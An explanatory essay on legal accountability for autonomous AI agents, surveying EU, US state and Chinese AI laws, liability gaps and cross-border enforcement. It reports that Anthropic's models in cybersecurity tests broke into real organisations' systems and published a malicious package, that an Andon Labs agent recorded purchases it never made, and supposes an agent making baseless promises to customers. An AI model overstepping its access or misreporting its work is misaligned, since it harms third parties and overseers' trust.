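# The limits of national and regional AI law, and the case for requiring human control of autonomous AI actions

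## What is an autonomous AI action, and who answers for it today?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods, signing agreements or running code, without a human directing each step. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Kolt (2026) uses a stricter textbook definition, under which an agent is a program that operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists over a long period, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals. Kolt thinks current systems are gradually beginning to meet it. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot produces, but an agent with a payment card can place an order itself, and somebody then owes the supplier money.

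Who answers for an autonomous AI action, and whether there will always be someone who does, is now a matter of legal debate. Most AI laws regulate model developers or particular categories of system, and each applies within one territory. Some argue that such laws cannot be enough on their own, and that certain acts, including owning property, registering a business and managing a company, should require a human who decides and answers for the result. Others think existing law is already adequate, and some would give AI systems legal rights of their own.

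### An agent told to run a shop

Suppose a small retail firm gives an agent a bank card, an email account and instructions to run a shop. The company that built the underlying AI model is the developer. The retail firm is the deployer, because it puts the system to use, and also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. If a software company instead operated shop-running agents for hundreds of shopkeepers, the software company would be the deployer and each shopkeeper would be a principal.

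A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings are natural persons. Entities such as companies are juristic persons, which is why the retail firm can sign a lease, own stock and be sued in its own name. Most companies also have limited liability, which means their owners normally lose only what they invested, whatever the company owes. If the owner invested $20,000 and the firm sells a faulty heater that burns down a $500,000 house, the victim can claim against everything the company has, but usually not against the owner's savings. Legislatures accepted this trade-off long before AI, largely to encourage investment. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, owe money or be sued.

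Human involvement can vary from one action to the next. With a human in the loop, the agent drafts an order for 400 candles, and the shopkeeper must approve it before it goes to the supplier. With a human on the loop, the agent sends the order itself while the shopkeeper watches and can cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the agent sends the order and nobody is watching, or nobody could step in before it takes effect. An autonomous AI action is one that takes effect without a human approving it first. The label fits single actions better than whole systems, since the same agent may reorder candles alone but need a signature for the lease. The definition also doesn't cover how much control an approval gives, and a shopkeeper who clicks through hundreds of orders a day may not be reading them.

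### Andon Market

A shop of roughly this kind has existed in San Francisco since April 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, signed a three-year lease on Union Street and instructed an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. Luna could go online and had a company payment card and a budget of $100,000. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). It operates through security cameras, email and a phone line. The human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

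In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. This seems about right for stock and prices. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog in the name of the shop's AI agent, Luna, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input, with questions going to "the Board" when the agent gets stuck. An agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, though. Lichtenberg describes another Andon Labs agent that, swamped with simultaneous requests from journalists, recorded purchases it had not made.

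Petersson's description is a poor fit for the decisions with the most legal weight. Andon Labs holds the lease and formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that no one's livelihood depends on the agent's judgment alone. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and headlines said that an AI had fired a human. In Stan's account, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Over those months it issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Eventually people at the lab told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

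So humans were at most on the loop for the candles and in the loop for the dismissal. The lab has described a smaller role for itself. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports, citing *Time*, that human management intervenes only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. Months of unpunished lateness are neither illegal nor unethical, but the lab still stepped in. The lab also seems to put little faith in human approval as a safeguard, since its company profile, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

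The experiment has gone poorly as a business. The shop had made sales but no profit by August, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate report of no customers during a visit and rapidly growing losses. Petersson concedes that agents do better with simpler businesses such as vending machines. The shop was still operating in November, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, used it to introduce a draft law that would let an agent be a company's legally recognised manager.

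Whose name is on the lease and the payroll matters more here than the profits. If Luna stocked a toy that injured a child, the parents could sue Andon Labs, an established company with human directors, because it chose to put its own name on both. A less careful operator could have used the name of a new company that owned nothing except the $100,000.

### Actions that no human chose

Andon Labs intended Luna to run a shop, but in the incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed between July and September 2026, agents did things that nobody had asked for or expected. The first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), concerned exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access.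 A misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave it access anyway, and in three cases models entered the systems of real organisations. In one of them, the model published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that its first search had missed.

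Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between July and September. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (roughly, their tendency to act as their developers intend), reasoning that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. By late August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both lax operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, after rerunning parts of the episodes with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also withdrew its confident July statements about what the models had believed, which were based on what the models wrote.

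The conditions were unusual, because the models had been instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which no human stepped in to stop the intrusions. Anthropic and its partner learned of the open connection only when they reviewed the records afterwards. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything. They know whom to hold responsible because Anthropic reviewed some 141,000 test runs and told them.

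### Tools and their users

The basic legal rule today is that software is property, like a van or a cash register, and courts attribute what it does to the person or firm using it.

American contract law has had explicit rules on automated transactions for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Despite the name, the statute gives the program no legal status of its own. Under UETA, two such programs can form a binding contract between their users even if no human knew of the deal or looked at its terms. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic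 agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

Under these rules, if the shop's agent orders 4,000 candles when the owner would have wanted 400, the firm has generally bought 4,000 candles. It might escape the contract if the supplier knew or should have known of the mistake, as it might if a human clerk had mistyped the number. UETA's special right to undo errors does not help a firm whose own program made the error, because it protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct it.

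UETA's official comments explain the approach by comparing the program to a tool, whose user is responsible for the results because a tool has no volition. The same comments raise the possibility that artificial intelligence would one day produce programs that act autonomously and not just automatically, and they leave it to the courts to adapt. E-SIGN's proviso has a similar gap, since it requires that an action be attributable to someone but does not settle when it is. This gap matters little for a program that follows fixed rules, but it matters more for one that devises its own plan.

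The best-known ruling outside contract law is a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later said that the airline did not allow retroactive applications, and it refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. Rivers (2024), who decided the claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus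 interest and fees.

The case is good evidence of how adjudicators are inclined to think, but limited evidence of anything more. As Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, reads it as an incremental step from earlier law on firms' liability for pre-programmed tools. Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, so a firm that had taken such care might have won.

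The default looks weakest on that qualification. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, asks whom a customer would sue if an agent sold faulty goods or stole a deposit. A person who starts a business has to register a name, an address and someone who can receive a lawsuit, but a person who releases an agent online doesn't have to register anything about it. Finding the human behind the agent may therefore be slow and expensive, and people are less likely to enforce their rights when doing so is expensive. Hadfield also doubts that finding the human would be enough, because courts rarely hold people responsible for things they couldn't have anticipated or prevented, and an agent with a broad instruction may do something its user never imagined.

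Kolt describes a start-up whose founder leaves the work to a team of agents. One collects data from websites, perhaps against their terms of use. Another borrows from patents, and a third produces sales forecasts optimistic enough to mislead investors. Each could do something that would be a civil or criminal wrong if a human did it. Yet the agents are not legal persons, and Kolt expects it to be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable. That doctrine makes employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even when the employer is blameless. It applies only if an employee has committed a wrong, and in law software cannot commit one.

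The seriousness of the problem depends a good deal on how courts come to describe the harm. In negligence cases, they commonly ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and much less often whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. A shopkeeper could easily foresee that an unsupervised agent might misdescribe goods, even without guessing that it would invent a false safety certificate for a particular heater, so a court could find it careless to have left the agent unsupervised. Each year, published accounts of reckless agents, including Anthropic's, make it harder for deployers to plead surprise. Existing law therefore probably reaches further than Hadfield's prediction implies, at least where the claimant can find a deployer with money.

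### The argument in four premises

The case for going beyond this default and beyond AI-specific laws (statutes and regulations written for AI systems or their developers) rests on four claims.

1. **AI-specific laws cover only some conduct.** An agent that orders stock and answers customers' emails may do a great deal of damage without falling under any of them. A critic would reply that contract, negligence, fraud and consumer law apply to the shop whether or not they mention AI.

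2. **These laws stop at borders.** The shop's agent could run on servers in one country for a principal in another and sell to customers in a third. A critic would reply that the same is true of shipping, banking and online fraud, which governments police, with some success, through the people and assets within their reach.

3. **Company and property law can put an artificial entity between a harm and its authors.** The entity might be a company with almost no assets and an agent making its daily decisions, or even, as some lawyers think possible, a company without any human members. A critic would reply that courts can already look behind sham companies, and that compulsory insurance would deal with empty ones whoever or whatever runs them.

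4. **Therefore some acts should have legal effect only if a human performs or approves them, and answers for the result.** A critic would reply that this follows only if the required human exercises real control, when people who approve a machine's output all day may end up signing whatever it puts in front of them.

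## What do AI-specific laws require, and what do they leave out?

The claim that AI-specific laws cover only some conduct is easiest to test with an example. Suppose three people run a small firm. They download an AI model that its developer has released for anyone to use, connect it to email, a browser and an account holding $50,000, and tell it to find profitable trades. The AI agent fills in an online form to create a new company, naming one of the three as the organiser. In the new company's name, it opens accounts, orders electronic components on credit and takes advance payments from customers, promising delivery dates without any basis. No human approves the orders or the promises. Then prices fall, and the new company owes suppliers and customers $2 million but has only $30,000 in the bank.

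Most of the AI-specific rules that might be relevant to this firm, in the European Union, three American states and China, do not apply to it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, works much like product-safety law. It bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and lighter ones for some others. It covers providers (those who develop a system, or put one into service under their own name), deployers, importers and distributors. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes its application as global.

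Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Some high-risk systems are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, put it through an assessment and design it so that humans can oversee it.

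These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

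Other parts of the Act already apply. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the postponement did not change the duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people. These providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

The three-person firm is both a provider, since it put the agent into service under its own name, and a deployer. It must take some measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the amended Act requires no particular level of knowledge. When its agent emails a human supplier, the supplier must be able to tell that the sender is an AI system. For small firms, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower, so if this firm's turnover is €400,000,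 its maximum is €12,000. The heavy duties do not apply, because forming a company, opening an account and buying on credit are not listed uses.

They might have arisen if the agent had hired somebody. If Andon Market were in Paris, Luna's selection of shop staff would probably count as a high-risk use from December 2027, but creating the company that employs them would not. The classification also depends on what the provider intended the system for, which is an awkward test for an agent told only to make a profit. The amending regulation does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

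### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), takes effect the same day, although some of its main duties begin a year later.

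The three statutes share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit.

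California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the software distributor Carahsoft gives the same figures for Illinois. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, whereas the EU's ceiling for a model developer of that size is 3%. In California and New York, frontier developers with less revenue must also publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the clauses setting these penalties mention only large developers.

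Few models meet the test. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had exceeded 10²⁶ operations in training as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which is enough for the EU's strictest tier of duties for general-purpose models. Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed the White House a month earlier, was not among the three. Outsiders may simply have been unable to estimate its training compute, in which case they also cannot easily check whether the law applies to it.

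The three-person firm is far below these thresholds. Under the RAISE Act, companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Retraining the model a little on its own data would not make the firm a frontier developer in California or New York, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

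The model's original developer might be covered, but it would not have to report the firm's $2 million loss. All three statutes define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The legislators did consider autonomous wrongdoing, and even specified theft by false pretence, which might well describe taking deposits for goods that will never arrive. But the firm's loss is only one five-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold.

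Under the same threshold, SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the intrusions it disclosed in 2026, in which its models entered real organisations' systems while no human was watching. By the company's account, nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models did not try to deceive their developer.

California's legislators chose this narrow scope deliberately. In SB 53's findings, they said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". Its predecessor, SB 1047, would also have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were, among other duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest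 models could give the public "a false sense of security". Because these laws are about catastrophes, it would be unfair to criticise them for ignoring a failed trade in electronic components, but they do not solve that problem either.

### China's generative AI measures

China has several sets of AI rules. The broadest of those relevant here is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content. Providers are responsible for that content and for protecting personal data, and must deal with and report illegal material. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm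 with the authorities. Penalties come mostly from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws contain no penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

The Measures exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. An agent that trades on behalf of the firm using it probably falls within that exemption. If the firm put the same agent on a public website to chat with Chinese customers, the Measures would probably apply to what the agent wrote there, but not to its creating a company.

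| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems; developers of general-purpose models | A banned or listed use, a regulated product, or direct contact with people; for models, being general-purpose, with stricter duties from 10²⁵ operations | For high-risk systems: risk management, records, assessment, human oversight. For systems in contact with people: disclosure | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
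| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure of owners | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
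| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services | Offering the service to the public in mainland China | Control of content, data protection; security assessment and filing for influential services | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |

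None of these laws is triggered by an AI system forming a company, opening an account or signing a contract. Laws triggered by such acts are rare, and the main exceptions are a few state bans on legal personhood for AI.

New York comes closest to requiring an accountable human, meaning an identifiable person with real power over an AI system who can be sued or prosecuted for what it does. A privately held large frontier developer must give the state three contacts and the names of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and must update the filing whenever ownership of the model changes. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. But owning part of a developer is not the same as controlling what a downloaded copy of its model does, and the filing would not identify the three people who set the model trading.

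### The gap in EU liability rules

The penalties in the table go to governments, so the people owed $2 million would get none of the money. Compensation depends on liability law. The EU planned two changes to that law and made one of them.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help claimants who had to prove fault. A claimant must normally show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Causation can be very hard to prove when an opaque system made the decision. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about a high-risk system. It could also have presumed the causal link if the claimant proved a relevant fault and showed that the fault had probably influenced what the system did. For a system that was not high-risk, such as the trading agent, the court could have presumed the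 link only if it also considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

The directive would have helped the suppliers modestly. They would still have had to prove that the founders were careless, perhaps because they let the agent promise delivery dates without access to any stock records. The directive also would not have required anyone to have the money to pay.

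The other change, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can seek compensation from the importer, and in some cases from a warehouse operator or an online platform.

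However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data suffered by natural persons. If the person has died, the family claims. Property and data used purely for professional purposes are excluded. Most of the trading company's creditors are businesses, and its customers have lost only money, so none of them can claim under it. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That might protect the developer of the downloaded model, although a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

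Suppose instead that the agent had imported a faulty heater that burned down a family's home. The family would now have a strong claim against the importer without having to prove that anyone was careless, but the importer is a company with only $30,000 to pay them.

### The case that general law is enough

General law still applies to firms where AI statutes leave gaps. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both provide that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights.

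Desai and Riedl (2025), who teach law and computing respectively at Georgia Tech, add a technical argument against equating software agents with human ones in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. The law tries to control human agents through duties and penalties, while software usually acts on the outside world through other software, using an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program will accept from another. If an agent with a vague instruction tried to order a thousand pizzas, as some legal scholars worry, the pizza chain's system would have to accept the order, and the chain can cap its size, require a valid card or ask for confirmation. Desai and Riedl point out that such arrangements already support more than $1 trillion a year of online retail in the United States, and they expect them to manage agents too.

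They do not think APIs solve everything. They would also have developers train agents to respect the duties of loyalty that human agents owe their principals, and make agents explain themselves well enough for users to prevent or reverse a mistake. All of this leaves responsibility with people. They cite Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot, and warn that talking about software as if it were human could lead to legal personhood and "liability shields" that erode accountability.

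They have more support than the debate suggests for the view that AI agents cannot be agents in the common-law sense. Kolt, whose proposals they criticise, reports an apparent consensus on this in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Kolt also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. If so, the law has to rely on the people who build and deploy the software.

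The argument from APIs works well for the component suppliers, whose ordering systems could have refused credit to a week-old company, as many suppliers would have done. It works less well for the customers, because the owner of an interface chooses its checks largely to protect itself, and the customers were using an interface that the agent had set up. Desai and Riedl themselves observe that legal scholars have neglected agents' effects on third parties and that computer science's theory of agents does not explicitly address them. The training they recommend is also less dependable here, because a firm that downloads a model can retrain it and weaken whatever the developer built in.

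Whether general law is enough then depends on who is left to sue. Desai and Riedl mention a business, reportedly worth $1.8 billion, whose chief executive used AI to build the website, write the advertisements and answer customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, the chief executive honoured them. Existing law works well for a company like that, which has a known person in charge, money to pay for mistakes and a reputation to protect. Varying the example of the three-person firm shows what happens as these disappear.

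Even if the three founders are known and well off, general law may leave most of the debt unpaid. The creditors can divide the new company's $30,000, which is 1.5 cents for each dollar owed, but to recover more they must show that the founders themselves did something wrong. That is possible if the founders knew the delivery dates were false. It is harder if they were merely careless, because common-law courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. This has little to do with AI, since the creditors would face the same problem if a human employee had made the same trades for a company with limited liability.

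If the founders are known but have no savings, they are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay damages. A successful claim would then be worth almost nothing. Criminal law could still punish them, but a prosecutor would usually have to prove dishonesty or recklessness, and the founders might well be truthful in saying that the agent acted without their knowledge. Insurance would help more, but none of the five AI laws requires the firm to have any.

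Finally, suppose the founders have money but nobody can find them because the name on the company's papers is false. The systems that Desai and Riedl describe can help identify a human where the AI statutes do not, because a bank that checks its customers' identities may hold the only reliable record of one. This protection is only as good as the weakest check the agent has to pass, and an agent paid in cryptocurrency may not need a bank.

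General law fails in the last two cases and the AI statutes do not fix it, but the two cases call for different remedies. Compulsory insurance would pay the creditors of founders who have no money, whether or not a human approved any trades. The requirement would be harder to enforce when nobody can identify the founders, because someone has to take out the policy.

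## Why does a law that stops at the border have trouble with AI agents?

The trading company's creditors will find it harder to get paid if its founders live abroad. Suppose the founders live in one country outside the EU, rent the agent's server in another and formed the company in a third, while most of the unpaid suppliers and customers are in France. French law may well apply to the sales, and a French court could order the company to pay. But French bailiffs can seize only assets in France, and the creditors would need a foreign court's help to collect anything else. Courts often help private creditors in this way, but they have traditionally refused to help foreign governments collect fines, which are the main penalty in most AI-specific laws.

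A law can apply to conduct abroad, as the EU AI Act does, and still be very hard to enforce there. This problem is older than AI, but four mechanisms also create it for AI agents, and some of them are stronger than before.

### Four ways around a border

Agents and models are easy to use across borders. A small firm that wanted to sell abroad used to need someone who knew the language, the paperwork and the customers. An agent now supplies much of that knowledge for the price of some computing, so the trading company could have 4,000 creditors in twenty countries. If it owed them $2 million in total, the average claim would be $500, too little to justify hiring a foreign lawyer.

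Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, a government with power over the developer can have it switched off everywhere. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes an American executive order of June 2026 that pulled a frontier model from the world market. Such an order would not affect the three founders, because they downloaded their model. A court could tell the original developer to stop distributing the weights, but every copy already downloaded, including the founders', would still work.

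Firms can also incorporate or rent servers where the rules are lighter, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares this to merchants docking a few miles further along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Marwala expects some AI developers to move too, but names none that has. Moving a large laboratory is expensive, but the trading company could move cheaply. If one country insisted on a human manager, the founders could incorporate in another by filling in an online form. If their hosting company started asking questions, they could copy the agent to a different server in an afternoon.

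Arbitrage lets firms move to countries with lighter rules, but governments may also lighten their own rules to compete for AI investment. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has offered investors unregulated AI, competitive taxes and a type of company that needs no human shareholders, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. The Next Web (2026) describes the aim as attracting ventures that would rather not answer to a regulator. Governments that intended to regulate more strictly face the same pressure. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, citing competitiveness, and that a British government that had pledged to regulate AI concentrated on securing American investment.

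### Arbitrage or fragmentation

A government that wants to stop arbitrage can extend its law to conduct abroad or shut out firms that do not comply. If many governments do this, companies face incompatible demands and may have to build a separate product for each country. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) centres on this trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, and treats AI regulation as a game between governments and companies.

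In a single country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to foreign conduct with effects at home. Companies can then leave, as Google left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. If they stay, the result may be compliance or a mixture of compliance and evasion.

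Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would cost more. Suppose a country requires a human to approve the trading company's orders, which costs $60,000 a year in wages, and the fine for having no such person is $400,000. If regulators catch one foreign offender in twenty each year, the expected fine is $20,000, and a company that cares only about money will evade. Regulators would have to catch more than 15% of offenders each year to make compliance cheaper. A company with only $30,000 in the bank can lose no more than that, so the threat of a fine would not make it spend $60,000 on wages even if regulators caught every offender.

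Lancieri and colleagues distinguish four possible outcomes between countries. The last column of the table shows each one for a rule that a human must approve a company's important decisions.

| Outcome | What governments and companies do | Example | Effect on a human-approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States | Binds companies formed at home, while some founders form theirs abroad |
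| International harmonisation | Governments use treaties, mutual recognition or coordinated rule-making | Closer merger rules, developed through the OECD and the International Competition Network | Founders meet much the same rule wherever they register |
| Unilateral imposition, or the "Brussels effect" | Companies adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere | Apple's worldwide change to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate | Firms that want customers in that market keep a human in charge everywhere |
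| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and companies build separate products or leave | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems | Each country shuts out companies that do not meet its own version |

Lancieri and colleagues expected something close to the last of these, which they called strategic fragmentation. Countries would insist on independence in the areas they cared about most, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate selectively in others. They thought a worldwide regime or a Brussels effect was unlikely in the short to medium term. They also warned that rules might converge in a worse way if companies persuaded many governments to adopt the light regulation that suited them.

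The framework sorts possible outcomes and gives historical examples from competition, privacy and intellectual property law, but it doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is. It also fits some companies better than others. Meta and Apple have products, reputations and revenue in Europe, so they would lose something by withdrawing. The trading company has no brand to protect and nothing in Europe to close down. A firm like that may lose almost nothing by evading the law, and a government's threat to exclude it matters only if banks, payment companies or websites within the government's reach carry out the exclusion.

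### Which rules need to be international?

Treaties are slow and expensive to negotiate, so it matters which rules for agents need one. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests four reasons for governing an AI issue internationally: harm may cross borders, companies may escape to jurisdictions with lighter rules, some governments may lack the capacity to regulate alone, and systems or records may need to work together across countries, which the paper calls interoperability.

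Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. They found strong benefits from international governance in five: oversight of companies that provide computing power, ways of tracing where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution, and bias reduction.

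None of the nine is about who may run a company, but the same factors can help sort the rules for agents. A duty to tell customers they are dealing with a machine can stay local, because each country can enforce it against the firms selling there, and its neighbours lose little if it doesn't. Incident reports are a better candidate for cooperation. When Anthropic's model published a malicious software package, anyone in the world could have installed it, and a warning in one country could have protected people in others.

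Records of who operates an agent especially need to work across borders. A French supplier gains little from another country's register if it cannot search it, or if officials there never checked the operator's name. Oversight of computing providers is more about preventing evasion, since the founders can rent a server wherever nobody asks who they are. Almost everywhere, regulators also have too little capacity. Chatham House contrasts the €1 billion that the EU allocated for implementing and enforcing the AI Act with the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, according to industry estimates. Smaller countries have much less, and would benefit from sharing tests and investigations.

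A requirement that every company have a human manager is unusually easy to avoid by incorporating abroad, because a single permissive country could register companies for founders everywhere. Employment law is harder to avoid, since a country can enforce it in a local shop whatever its neighbours do. The case for international agreement on rules for agents is therefore strongest for those on company formation and on identifying operators.

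Even a rule that every country accepted could fail because of poor wording. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws that rely on badly chosen terms, gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they never counted as being in orbit. The Soviets agreed to a better-worded ban in 1979. A treaty requiring every company to have a human manager would have a similar loophole if it let founders hire a stranger as manager in name only.

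### Cooperation at the end of 2026

The most formal attempt at cooperation is a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe (2026). The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Its 21 signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China.

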